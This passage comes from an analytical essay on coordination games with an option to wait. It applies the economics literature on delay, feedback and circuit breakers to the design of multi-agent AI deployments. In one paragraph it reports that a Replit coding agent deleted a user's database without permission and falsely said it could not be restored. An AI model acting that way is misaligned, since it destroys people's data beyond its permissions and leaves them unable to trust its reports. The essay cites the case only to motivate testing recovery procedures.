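| None | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| k close to 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| k = 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

When errors are tiny, almost every agent judges correctly at the early date, so there is little left to learn and few agents lose payoff by waiting. The average payoff then depends only on the threshold and is highest at an intermediate k.

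When the errors are as large as the variation in θ, many agents that switch early make a mistake they cannot undo. An intermediate k still gives the lowest threshold, but the average payoff is higher when waiting barely reduces an agent's payoff, because nearly everyone learns the facts before acting. Dasgupta's own calculations also show this reversal, with an intermediate k giving the highest payoff at σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, and the lowest possible k giving the highest payoff at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

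An operator therefore has to decide what the option to wait is meant to achieve. If agents have poor information and the only aim is to get the format adopted, it helps if agents lose something by waiting. But they should lose little by waiting if the losses of services that switch to a failed format also matter.

### How much tolerance for different dates the payoffs need

In Dasgupta's model, the option to wait makes shortfalls rarer but does not eliminate them. Larson (2016), in *Strategic Delay in Global Games*, reaches a stronger conclusion for an investment game: if delay does not reduce payoffs too much, efficient investment occurs whenever it is "worth waiting for". Without the option, efficient joint action is possible only when it is also risk-dominant. With two agents, joint action is risk-dominant when joining is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other is equally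 likely to join or stay out. Shortfalls in global games normally result from uncertainty about what others will do, but in Larson's game this uncertainty can encourage agents to wait in a way that makes investment succeed.

In Dasgupta's model, early and late switches count equally towards success. Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart (2007), in *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning*, studied how much this assumption matters. In their model, two agents can each switch once, in any of many rounds. Neither sees what the other does, but both receive new private information about θ in every round. For θ between 0 and 1, the project succeeds only if both switch. Payoffs shrink from round to round.

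Suppose that joining is not risk-dominant and that the game is long enough for the agents' information to become very accurate. If both agents must switch in the same round, the project almost always fails for any θ below 1. If they may switch in different rounds, it almost always succeeds for any θ above 0.

1. An agent that is confident enough that θ is at least 1 switches whatever it expects of the other, because the project will then succeed anyway.
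2. Suppose that θ is in fact slightly below 1. Random errors make each agent's estimate fluctuate around the true value, so over a long game each agent is very likely to become confident, at least once, that θ is 1 or more. It then switches, and the switch counts for the rest of the game.
3. Each agent can foresee this about the other, so it is willing to switch as soon as it is confident that θ is at least slightly below 1. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower values, and continues down to 0.

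The number of rounds this takes may be very large. Suppose an agent needs 90 per cent confidence that θ is at or above some level, and θ is exactly at that level. The agent then has a 10 per cent chance of being that confident in any given round. Its estimates are correlated across rounds, because each builds on the previous ones. If they were independent, it would have a 96 per cent chance of reaching the required confidence at least once in thirty rounds. But if every round brings equally accurate information, the errors in its estimates at rounds 10 and 1,000 still have a correlation of 0.1. The theorem guarantees success in a sufficiently long game, which may be much longer than any operator would allow. If the agents' information is very accurate from the beginning, there is no long delay, because both switch in the first round.

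Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart (2012), in *Dynamic coordination with individual learning*, generalise the result to payoffs that are "sufficiently tolerant of non-simultaneous coordination". They also identify conditions under which agents settle on the risk-dominant action instead, as in a one-date game. A switch to a new message format is tolerant in this sense if the first service to switch can store its outgoing messages until the others can read them. It is much less tolerant if orders are lost every minute between the first switch and the last. Intermediate cases can be hard to predict. Heidhues and Melissas, in *Equilibria in a Dynamic Global Game*, find that several equilibria can exist when adopters benefit more from others adopting in the same period than in a different one.

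The result also holds only if the action that helps the group is the irreversible one. If an agent switches in round 3, the other can still rely on that switch in round 50. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a project that needed both agents to choose "join" again in every round would fail for any θ below 1. Letting a service switch back would protect it from its own mistakes but make its switch less useful to the others.

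Waiting can help in another way if the safe action is also irreversible. *Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020) studies games in which an agent can take the safe action at once or wait and then choose. An agent that wanted the safe action could have taken it at once, so an agent that waits signals that it intends to take the action that is best for the group. If services could commit permanently to the old format, one that held off would encourage the others. In Dasgupta's model, waiting shows only that an agent was not confident enough to switch.

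### The assumptions behind the result

Dasgupta's formula requires very many agents. One agent's choice then has no effect on the share that switches early, and waiting agents learn just as much whether many or few others wait, as long as that share isn't zero. This avoids the problem in the ordering example, where the two agents learned nothing if both waited.

A small group does not have this protection. Suppose ten services use an early cutoff of 0.3 and σ is 0.1. The chance that none of them switches early is 79 per cent if θ is 0.1 and 99 per cent if θ is 0. A late agent that sees no early switches can hardly tell these cases apart, even though the format would work if nine services switched in the first case and needs all ten in the second.

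*Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) also notes that late agents can recover θ exactly only in an infinite group. For finite groups, it shows that at least as many agents join with the option to wait as without it when late success is worth little enough compared with early success.

The agents' errors also have to be independent. If all the services run copies of one model and make the same error, they all switch early or none do. Late agents then learn nothing from the share that switched early beyond what they already knew from their own signals.

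Another assumption is that agents observe the early agents accurately. *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game* (Qi, 2022) considers a similar game in which the payoff rises gradually with the number of agents that join. Without feedback about early actions, the option to wait changes nothing, because every agent that will join does so at the first date. Feedback of any accuracy improves coordination. It makes agents more demanding about joining at the early date than they would be in a one-date game, and less demanding at the late date. Qi also finds that an agent can learn more about the underlying conditions from others' actions than from an equally precise direct measurement, if the private signals behind those actions are accurate enough.

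However, showing every agent the same exact count can bring back the original problem. In Dasgupta's model, each late agent sees the early share with a slightly different error. If they all see the exact share, they all know θ. When the early agents are too few to succeed alone, the late agents may then all join or all stay out, depending on what they expect each other to do. Park and colleagues use an exact public count and assume that the late agents choose the outcome best for all of them. An operator who publishes a live count of switched services would need a rule with the same effect, such as an instruction to join whenever the remaining services are enough for success.

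The last assumption is that private errors are small. Park and colleagues drop it, using payoffs that rise with the number of agents that join. They find that for any cost of delay, the option to wait raises the average payoff if the errors are small enough. For errors of any size, it also does so if delay is costly enough. Outside these ranges, the option can lower the average payoff. Araujo and Guimaraes find in *The Effect of Options on Coordination* that the freedom to delay can cause severe coordination failures.

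## When the option to wait makes coordination worse

In Dasgupta's model, an agent that waits can infer the underlying conditions from the share of agents that acted early, even when that share is tiny. Real feedback is usually cruder. A dashboard may report only that a fifth of services have switched, and a few early switches may look like test traffic. Chamley and Zhou (2022), in *Individual delay, Learning, and Aggregate Coordination with strategic complementarities*, study agents that learn only whether early action has passed a visible level. They find that being able to wait with little loss then makes joint action succeed less often. A 2025 CV from Tsinghua's PBC School of Finance, where Zhou teaches, still lists the study as a working paper.

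### Feedback with a visible level

The game is close to Dasgupta's, with c again the cost of joining, but an agent that joins late receives only a fraction δ of the net payoff, so the fractional cost of delay is k = 1 − δ. After the early date, waiting agents see a notice if the share of agents that joined early is at least v. If they see no notice, none of them joins in equilibrium, because its absence is bad news about θ.

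Suppose that waiting is cheap. Few agents then act early, and a notice appears only when conditions are so good that the early agents are enough by themselves. The threshold follows in four steps:

1. An agent whose private signal is exactly at the early cutoff regards every early share as equally likely, as in the one-date game. It therefore expects a notice with probability 1 − v.
2. If a notice appears, the agent can join a certain success, so waiting is worth δ(1 − v)(1 − c).
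3. If the agent puts the probability of success at P, acting early is worth P − c. The two options are equal when P = c + δ(1 − v)(1 − c).
4. Only early agents affect success, so P equals the success threshold for the same reason as in the one-date game.

The threshold is therefore

θ* = c + δ(1 − v)(1 − c),

which is always higher than c, the threshold without the option. Late agents join in large numbers after a notice, but they arrive when the outcome no longer depends on them.

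If agents lose a lot by waiting, more of them act early, and the notice can appear while the action still needs more participants. Agents that waited can then rule out the worst conditions, so some become confident enough to join, and the threshold falls below c. The table applies Chamley and Zhou's equations to the new message format from Dasgupta's model, with c = 0.3 and a notice once 20 per cent of services have switched.

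| Payoff lost by switching late | Success threshold | Largest share a format can require and still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No option to wait | 0.30 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.19 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 5% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.85 | 15% |

Nearly every feasible format succeeds when the loss is just above 10.7 per cent, but just below that point, only formats that need less than about a fifth of the services do. Dasgupta's formula has no such jump, and in his model waiting without any loss leaves the threshold at 0.3. Chamley and Zhou attribute the difference to his feedback signal, which they say makes even very low early activity a clear measure of θ.

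The favourable rows are also less dependable than the unfavourable ones. When private errors are small, the late agents' cutoff is unstable, so a slight deviation grows. If a few more agents than expected join after the notice, joining becomes attractive to others too, until all join. But if agents had foreseen this, those at the early cutoff would have preferred to act at once, so the original cutoffs would not have been an equilibrium.

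AI agents are likely to lose little by waiting. Chamley and Zhou note that a short interval between decisions has the same effect as a low discount rate. A service that loses 5 per cent of its benefit by switching a week late loses almost nothing by waiting a minute to check again. An agent that can check every minute may wait many times, and the two-date formula does not give the threshold for that case. But the formula does suggest that frequent opportunities to reconsider can leave too few agents willing to go first.

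### Changing what waiting agents can see

An operator can often change the participation level that triggers a notice more easily than the loss from waiting. With c = 0.3 and a loss of 5 per cent from waiting, a notice at 20 per cent participation gives a threshold of 0.83. Moving the notice to 5 per cent participation lowers the threshold to about 0.23, which is better than having no option to wait. Moving it to 90 per cent lowers the threshold to 0.37, because agents have little reason to wait for a notice that will probably never come, but this is still worse than having no option to wait.

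The most harmful feedback in these examples is news of success itself. Suppose that a waiting agent can check only whether the new format already works. Waiting then pays off exactly when early agents have succeeded without it, and the threshold becomes

θ* = c/(1 − δ(1 − c)).

This threshold is higher than c however much waiting reduces the payoff. With c = 0.3, it is 0.46 when waiting halves the payoff and 0.90 when waiting reduces it by 5 per cent. "Switch once the format works" is therefore sensible advice for any single agent but works badly as a general instruction.

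Information that doesn't depend on early action avoids this problem. Chamley and Zhou consider a notice that appears whenever θ is above a fixed level, regardless of how many agents have joined. In the format example, the notice could be the result of the operator's compatibility test. Suppose the test succeeds whenever θ is at least 0.1, and waiting costs 5 per cent. In one equilibrium, agents switch early only if they are about 90 per cent sure that the test will succeed, and all the others switch if it does. The services then adopt every format with θ above 0.1, even though the cost of waiting is low.

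That outcome is not guaranteed. Even after a successful test, a format may need most of the remaining services to join, and each may stay out if it expects the others to. The test provides information about the conditions but doesn't commit any service to joining.

### A loss even with perfect feedback

The option to wait can still do harm when agents have a more accurate count. In Park and colleagues' two-stage game, it can lower the average payoff even though late agents know the underlying conditions exactly.

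Park and colleagues' variable measures the difficulty of a task, so θ in Dasgupta's sense is 1 minus their variable. After this conversion, an early agent receives

(share that joins at either date) + θ − 1,

and a late agent receives a fraction δ of that amount (γ in their notation). If everyone joins, each early agent gets θ. Joint action is therefore worthwhile whenever θ is above 0. Before anyone receives a signal, θ is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so conditions are favourable about 84 per cent of the time.

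The value of the second stage, V(σ, γ), is the average equilibrium payoff with the option to wait minus the average without it. The paper's third theorem is the earlier result that V is positive when private errors are small enough or delay reduces payoffs enough. When errors are small, early agents can rely on late ones to join whenever θ is positive, and the threshold falls from 0.5 towards 0 as errors shrink. When delay greatly reduces payoffs, few agents want to wait, but those that do still join later for a small gain, which raises the early agents' payoffs.

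Park and colleagues also plot the region of error sizes and discount factors where V is negative. The next table gives average payoffs calculated from their equations.

| Value of late success compared with early success (δ) | Average payoff, σ = 0.5 | Average payoff, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No option to wait | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

With fairly accurate signals, the option to wait helps in every row. With very poor signals, it hurts at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.7 and helps slightly at δ = 0.9. The losses in this table are small, at most about 2 per cent of the average payoff.

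They arise because agents with poor signals do well to join, since conditions are favourable on average. Without the option to wait, about 98 per cent of them join. At δ = 0.7, only 79 per cent join early, and the rest lose 30 per cent of their payoff each time the action turns out to be worthwhile. When conditions are bad, the agents that waited avoid a loss, but the early agents lose more because fewer others joined them. An agent deciding whether to wait doesn't take the early agents' extra losses into account.

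This is also why the equilibrium differs from the best policy. Park and colleagues show that agents choosing for themselves generally do not maximise the average payoff, and that the option to wait can reduce welfare in equilibrium even when a better early cutoff would have increased it. In the example with σ = 2 and δ = 0.7, instructing every agent to join at once regardless of its private signal would give an average payoff of 1, the mean of θ, while the agents' own choices give 0.97. An operator who writes the agents' instructions can avoid this loss without removing the option, but needs to know how good conditions are on average.

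### What late agents do when two outcomes are possible

Park and colleagues' results also depend on their assumption that late agents always settle on the outcome that is best for all of them, which rules out cases where too few agents join in the second stage. Suppose θ is 0.4 and 30 per cent of agents have joined early. If all the others now join, everyone gains, but if none of them do, the early joiners lose money.

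One way to test this assumption is to suppose the opposite, that late agents join only if the early agents alone have already made joining worthwhile. This is also an equilibrium of the second stage, because a late agent that joined while the other late agents stayed out would lose.

When private errors are tiny, an agent at the early cutoff knows θ almost exactly and regards every early share as equally likely. With probability θ, the early share is large enough, everyone else joins, and the agent gains (1 − δ)θ by having acted early instead of late. With probability 1 − θ, the share is too small, and the agent loses (1 − θ)/2 on average. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives

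(1 − δ)θ² = (1 − θ)²/2, so θ* = 1/(1 + √(2(1 − δ))).

The threshold without the option is 0.5. Under Park and colleagues' assumption, the option lowers it to 0 for any δ below 1. Under the opposite assumption, the threshold with the option is 0.44 at δ = 0.2, 0.5 at δ = 0.5, 0.56 at δ = 0.7 and 0.69 at δ = 0.9. The option then does harm whenever late success is worth more than half as much as early success, and helps only when it is worth less. Real agents may behave somewhere between these extremes. The calculation shows that the benefit in the small-error case can depend almost entirely on how the late agents resolve their own coordination problem.

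The multiple equilibria that Heidhues and Melissas find have a different cause, the timing of payoffs. Suppose two services lose messages during any week in which only one of them has switched. If each expects the other to switch this week, both should switch now, but if each expects the other to switch next week, both should wait. The deferral option means they have to agree on when to switch as well as whether to switch, and a service that guesses the wrong week loses messages even though both wanted the new format.

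### Waiting for others and postponing one's own action

Araujo and Guimaraes find that two kinds of waiting have opposite effects. Letting agents wait longer for others to follow once they have acted helps agents reach the good outcome, but letting them postpone their own action harms coordination.

Suppose a joint computing job needs four agents to reserve machines. If each reservation stays valid for an hour, an agent can reserve now and give the others time to respond. If each agent can instead take an extra hour to decide whether to reserve, the others have no reservation from it to respond to while it waits.

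Araujo and Guimaraes show that very patient agents may receive arbitrarily low expected payoffs even when successful coordination would bring arbitrarily large returns. Patient agents lose little by postponing, so this result is consistent with the danger that Chamley and Zhou find in a different model. When the two freedoms are similar in size, agents choose the risk-dominant action, as they would in a game with one date. Extending both deadlines equally may therefore be no better than a single simultaneous decision.

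An operator who wants more joint action should make offers and reservations last longer before giving agents more time to make them. But this ties up resources while an agent waits for partners, and an agent that cannot cancel an early reservation risks a loss if the partners never join.

### Which action the agent can take back

In *Coordination via Delay*, Jin and colleagues argue that waiting signals cooperation when the safe action is irreversible. The published version (2023) also tests this argument with human subjects.

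In a two-player example, each player chooses action A or action B. If both choose A, each receives 4, but a player who chooses A alone receives nothing. A player who chooses B receives 3 whatever the other does. Choosing A is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the other is at least 75 per cent likely to choose it, so many players choose B and forgo the higher payoff.

In the main version with a deferral option, B is irreversible and players can take it at the first date or wait. Those who wait learn whether anyone took B and then choose between A and B. There is no penalty for waiting. A player who intends to take B regardless gains nothing by waiting and may mislead another player into choosing A. Jin and colleagues assume that players don't harm others unless they benefit from it. Under this assumption, repeatedly discarding strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than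 another leaves only the strategy of waiting, then choosing A if everyone else waited and B otherwise.

The experiment used groups of four, in which A paid its full amount only if all four members chose it. Some subjects stayed in the same group and others met new partners at random. The experimenters asked each subject for a complete plan covering every message they might see. They measured efficiency as the percentage of groups in which all four members ended up choosing A. The deferral option raised efficiency significantly with both fixed and random groups, and the vast majority of subjects used the strategy that the theory predicts. In a separate task, more than 90 per cent of subjects in the random-matching treatments showed the mild concern for others that the theory requires.

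According to Chamley and Zhou's summary of an earlier version of the experiment, the option to delay made coordination on the reversible action more likely but impaired coordination on the irreversible one. A one-way switch to a new message format is an irreversible action.

Chamley and Zhou regard the experiment as consistent with their model for the case where waiting barely reduces payoffs. The results match the model only in the direction of the effect, because subjects knew the payoffs and had no underlying conditions to learn about. The experiment is evidence about uncertainty over other people's choices, and does not directly measure how much AI agents would lose by waiting for a noisy count.

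If the irreversible action is the useful one, an operator could make it reversible for a time instead of asking agents to wait. *Dynamic coordination with payoff and informational externalities* (Zhou, 2024) studies two players who can each make a reversible investment that pays only when both have invested. Each player learns from a private signal and from the other's actions, and their choices determine who leads and who follows.

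In the message format example, suppose all services decide at one date, and those that switched can return to the old format at a total loss of 0.1 once it becomes clear that too few have joined. A failed switch then loses 0.1 instead of 0.3, while a successful one still gains 0.7. If P is the probability of success, a service is willing to switch when 0.7P is at least 0.1(1 − P), which means P must be at least 12.5 per cent. By the earlier argument about ranks, the option to return lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.125.

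This calculation assumes that services return to the old format only when the new one is certain to fail. A service that predicts others might return may do so first, and enough early withdrawals can cause a format to fail when it would otherwise have worked. The trial period therefore needs an end date, after which services can no longer return, and a rule that stops them from leaving earlier while the new format could still succeed.

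### When joint action is the harm

A low success threshold is desirable only when the group wants the action to succeed. In a bank run, each depositor may have a good reason to withdraw if they expect others to, but together the withdrawals can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. AI agents that manage money for many companies could cause the same kind of run. An option that helps more agents join would then increase the harm. If agents lose little by waiting, the delay that prevents a useful migration could protect the bank.

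Chamley and Zhou illustrate this with numbers from a currency crisis. Speculators who borrow at 24 per cent a year for two weeks pay roughly 1 per cent in interest, and a successful attack earns them about 10 per cent. Attacking therefore costs about a tenth of the gain, so c = 0.1. Applied to a bank, θ is the share of deposits that the bank does not hold in reserve, and a run succeeds if the share of depositors who join it is at least as large as the reserve.

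If everyone must decide at once, the threshold is 0.1, and the bank needs reserves of 90 per cent of deposits to be safe. In a second case, depositors can wait, which loses them 1 per cent of the payoff, and they notice a run once 10 per cent have withdrawn. The formula for small waiting losses then gives a threshold of 0.902 (0.911 in the February 2022 draft), so reserves of just under 10 per cent are enough. Most depositors prefer to watch for a run before joining one, so the run does not start.

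With these numbers, the option to wait protects the bank only if the level at which depositors notice a run is above 8.3 per cent. If they notice at 5 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.03 and the bank needs reserves of about 97 per cent, more than if nobody could wait. If waiting costs half a per cent instead of 1, the minimum level drops to about 4 per cent, so the option protects the bank again when depositors notice at 5 per cent. A bank could hardly measure the cost of waiting and the level at which depositors notice a run accurately enough to rely on this protection.

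Concealing early withdrawals would make a run less likely in this model. If depositors learn of a run only when the bank fails, reserves of about 8 per cent are enough. Chamley and Zhou likewise conclude that a political regime that wants to survive would suppress even small demonstrations and any news of the suppression. The model describes how waiting can preserve a status quo, but it does not establish that preserving it is good. Secrecy can also keep depositors in an insolvent bank.

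Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, propose giving agents more information instead of less, through an alert that promptly warns of an impending disaster. In their model, agents choose whether and when to attack, and they lose more the longer they wait. A disaster can happen because the fundamentals are weak or because agents panic and attack despite sound fundamentals. If agents have some doubt about whether their own actions are correct, waiting for the alert and following it is the only strategy consistent with every agent reasoning well about the others. This eliminates panic but not disasters caused by weak fundamentals.

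Basak and Zhou compare the alert to bank stress tests and analyses of whether a country can sustain its debt. For agents that share a financial service, the equivalent would be a trusted monitor that warns all of them in time to act. An agent that receives no warning then has a reason to keep waiting. If the warning can come too late, not receiving one is no longer good evidence of safety, and agents again have a reason to withdraw before the others do.

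## Estimating the cost of delay and the quality of information

In Chamley and Zhou's model, the success threshold jumps when the loss from waiting crosses a particular value, about 10.7 per cent in the message format example. To know whether its agents are above or below such a value, an operator needs to estimate the cost of delay, k, and the quality of the information that arrives during a wait, meaning how reliably it separates actions that will work from actions that won't. Both are easiest to define for a single agent.

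### A wait that informs imperfectly

Consider again the order that an agent cannot cancel, which brings a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss L. An agent that waits rarely learns the whole truth. More often it gets a fallible check, such as a reference from another customer. Let h be the chance that the check approves a sound order, and f the chance that it approves a bad one. If the agent orders only after an approval, waiting is worth

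δ[p·h·G − (1 − p)·f·L],

where δ = 1 − k is the share of the payoff left after the wait.

With p = 0.8, G = 10 and L = 20, acting now is worth 4. A check with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3 prevents 70 per cent of the losses, which adds 2.8 on average, and blocks 10 per cent of the gains, which subtracts 0.8. The check therefore raises the value of the order from 4 to 6. If δ is 0.9, waiting for the check is worth 5.4, while waiting without learning anything is worth 3.6.

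This formula reduces the loss along with the gain, which suits a contract with a fixed end date because a late start shortens a bad contract as well as a good one. If the loss stays at full size, as it did in the first version of this example, δ should multiply only the gain. Waiting is then worth 5.28 with the check and 3.2 without it.

Obeying a weak check can be worse than ignoring it. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.5, an agent that obeys the check gets 2.52, while one that waits and orders anyway gets 3.6. A rejection should stop the agent only if the losses it prevents, (1 − p)(1 − f)L, exceed the gains it blocks, p(1 − h)G.

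An operator can estimate h and f by running the check on past orders whose outcomes it knows. The estimate of f is usually less certain because bad orders are rare. If a log of 1,000 orders contains 20 bad ones and the check approves six of them, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. That uncertainty doesn't affect the decision here, since waiting beats acting now for any f below 0.69. Once the check is in use, the agent never places the orders it rejects, so the log no longer records which of them were sound. Occasional trials on orders with known outcomes can provide the missing information.

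Estimates of the size of the loss should be based on tested recovery procedures rather than the agent's account. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted an entrepreneur's database without permission and told him that nobody could restore it. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's saved checkpoints in fact allowed a recovery.

### The longest wait worth having

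The check in the example raises the value of the order from 4 to 6, so waiting for it is worthwhile if the delay removes less than a third of the payoff. If each minute of delay removes 1 per cent of the remaining payoff, the check has to arrive within 40 minutes. A perfect check would raise the value to 8 before delay, so the longest wait that any evidence could justify is nearly 69 minutes.

When evidence arrives gradually, the best wait is shorter than the longest acceptable one. Suppose that a monitor never raises a false alarm and has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a bad order in each minute, if it has not already done so. An agent that waits t minutes and then orders unless the monitor has raised an alarm gets, on average,

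0.99^t × (8 − 4 × 0.9^t).

| Wait in minutes | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5.36 |
| 17 | 6.18 |
| 30 | 5.79 |
| 68 | 4.04 |
| 69 | 3.997 |

The best wait is 17 minutes. By then, if the order was bad, the monitor has probably already exposed it, so another minute of waiting costs more than the loss it is likely to prevent. Waits of up to 68 minutes are still better than acting at once, and an operator who knew only that might set the hold at 68 minutes, four times too long.

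If the evidence arrives all at once, as with confirmation that a copy is complete, the agent should either act now or wait until it arrives, because a shorter wait has the drawbacks of delay without providing any new information.

These sums count only the agent's own loss from delay. If four other agents can't start until a coding agent merges its change, a ten-minute wait delays the five agents by a combined 50 minutes. An agent that considers only its own ten minutes will wait too often.

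### How deployments compare

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figure for how often agents face such decisions. Of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, about 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. In a task of 100 calls, a one-minute hold on every call would add 100 minutes, while a hold on only the irreversible calls would add 48 seconds on average. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 21.5 per cent of tools irreversible, which is compatible with the 0.8 per cent figure if agents rarely call those tools.

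The figure is rough because Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify each call in isolation, and could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. A call that looks reversible on its own may become irreversible once another agent builds on its result. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the average is a poor guide to payments or robots.

| Deployment | Cost of a minute's delay | What can arrive during the wait | Whether others' actions are visible |
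|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents on a shared repository | Small, unless a person or another agent is waiting | Test results and other agents' changes | Yes, once the agents have published them |
| Cloud repair during an outage | Another minute of outage | Monitor readings and the results of other repairs | Partly, though the effects of several repairs mix |
| Payments | Often nothing before a deadline, and a great deal after it | Confirmation from the recipient and fraud checks | Inside one company's ledger, but rarely outside it |
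| Automated trading | Possibly the whole gain, within a fraction of a second | New prices, completed trades and news | Trades are visible, but intentions are not |
| Physical robots | Idle time if the robot can stop safely, and possibly damage if it can't | Sensor readings and other robots' positions | Movements are visible, but plans only if robots share them |

For coding agents, how much a delay matters depends mostly on whether a person is watching. Anthropic reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, so a one-minute hold would more than double a typical turn. When people interrupted it, 17 per cent of the time it was because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. In the longest-running sessions, where it worked for more than 45 minutes at a stretch, a minute would hardly matter. An agent can also learn a lot by waiting. When Claude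 Code stopped by itself, 21 per cent of the time it was to gather diagnostic information or test results. Checking for other agents' changes is also becoming more important. Anthropic notes in a separate study of Claude Code that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

In an outage, the agent has to subtract the damage done while it waits from the value a check adds. If the outage does 0.2 units of damage a minute, in the units of the ordering example, a check that raises the value of a repair from 4 to 6 is worth waiting for if it takes less than ten minutes. If the damage is 1 unit a minute, the limit is two minutes. The same check can therefore be worth running at night, when few customers use the service, but not at noon.

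An agent loses nothing by holding a payment due at five o'clock until the afternoon, so even weak evidence justifies a delay. Evidence is also more valuable here because a settled payment is hard to reverse. But if every agent waits until just before the deadline, several may check the same account balance at 4:59, each see enough money for its own payment, and together overdraw the account. A single agent's cost of delay does not include this risk.

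A robot's waiting time includes the time it needs to stop. A cart moving at 1.5 metres a second travels three metres during a two-second check, so deciding to wait helps only if the cart starts braking before it reaches the danger. Once it has stopped, waiting longer may do little harm. Anthropic's data include some laboratory work of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, tool calls for moving reactive chemicals had an average risk score of 4.8, compared with 3.6 for deploying patches to live web applications and 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading. Their autonomy scores rose as risk fell, at 2.9, 4.8 and 7.7 respectively. Anthropic chose these groups as extreme examples, so they don't show that people generally supervise riskier agents more closely.

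### Batch auctions

Financial markets are the best-documented case of imposed delay among automated actors. Most exchanges process orders continuously. When news changes the value of a share, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer, and a trader who arrives a thousandth of a second later gets nothing. Almost all of the cost of delay here comes from being slower than a rival rather than from the passage of time.

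Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. With that interval, a trader who is a thousandth of a second faster than another benefits from the speed only if the interval closes between the arrival of their two orders, which happens after about 1 per cent of news events. Otherwise both orders enter the same auction, and the better price wins.

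Because every trader waits, nobody loses a place in the queue by waiting. If only some traders had to wait, the others would take the profitable trades first. The same is true of agents that compete for a limited resource, such as computing time. Collecting requests over a shared interval also lets a system detect combinations that it would miss if it handled them one at a time. For example, a storage system that collects deletion requests for a minute can detect that two agents are about to delete the last two copies of an archive.

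In a letter to the US regulator of futures markets, Budish and colleagues also argue, from theory rather than measurement, that batching should make small flash crashes (sudden price collapses that quickly reverse) less likely. They reason that batching encourages traders to offer more shares near the current price, so a large order moves the price less.

### Trading halts and the rush to act first

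A trading halt, or circuit breaker, is a longer hold that begins only when prices move by a set amount. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the day's trading. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the breaker was triggered once before 2020 and four times within ten days in March 2020.

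When traders can see what will trigger a hold, they have a reason to act before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that a halt will leave them unable to sell. As the market approaches the trigger, some sell early, which pushes prices closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The ordering example shows how strong the incentive to act early can be. Waiting for the check is worth 5.4 if the agent remains free to act. Suppose a hold would delay the order until only a third of its value was left, making waiting worth 2. The agent should then order without waiting for the check if it thinks the chance of a hold is above 41 per cent. If early orders also make a hold come sooner, each agent that rushes raises the chance of a hold for the others.

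The most dramatic example is China's circuit breaker of January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved by 5 per cent and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached the limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., with only about a minute of trading in between. Regulators suspended the breaker from the next day.

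Prices might have fallen anyway, so the timing alone doesn't establish a magnet effect. Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second records of Chinese index futures (contracts whose value follows the share index) in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. As the index neared the limit, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, while the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility changed little. Traders also demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of offers stayed about the same. In a comparison period without the breaker, which included a market move large enough to have triggered it, distance from the limit did not predict jumps.

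Other studies of the same episode reach different conclusions. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts failed to stabilise the market and that prices took longer to adjust to new information. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the two limits. The rule was in force for only four trading days, which is too little data for any study to rule out much.

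The US evidence is also mixed. Chen and colleagues find that between 2013 and 2020, volatility and trading volume in S&P 500 futures rose near the circuit-breaker trigger, as their model predicts, but large falls may cause both even without a breaker. Research by the WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts of March 2020 and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The exchanges have an interest in this result because they operate the halts, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also finds a stabilising effect overall. However, volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, and exchanges reopened at noticeably different times.

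A planned freeze clearly gives agents an incentive to rush, though the size of that incentive is unclear. Suppose an operator tells agents that it will freeze all deletions once a disk is 90 per cent full. An agent that needs space may start deleting at 85 per cent, before it has checked what the files are. According to Vereckey, Chen advises setting market triggers well outside ordinary fluctuations and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. For the disk, the trigger could be two agents requesting deletion of the same file. Agents would then have less to gain from rushing, because the hold would affect only conflicting requests.

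### When others' actions are more informative than a measurement

An agent that waits can measure the underlying conditions directly or watch what other agents do. In the message format example, it can run a compatibility test or count the services that have already switched. Qi shows exactly when the count is more informative. In his two-date model, an agent that joins receives r, which represents the conditions, plus the share of agents that join. Raising r by one unit therefore increases the agent's payoff by as much as going from nobody joining to everybody joining.

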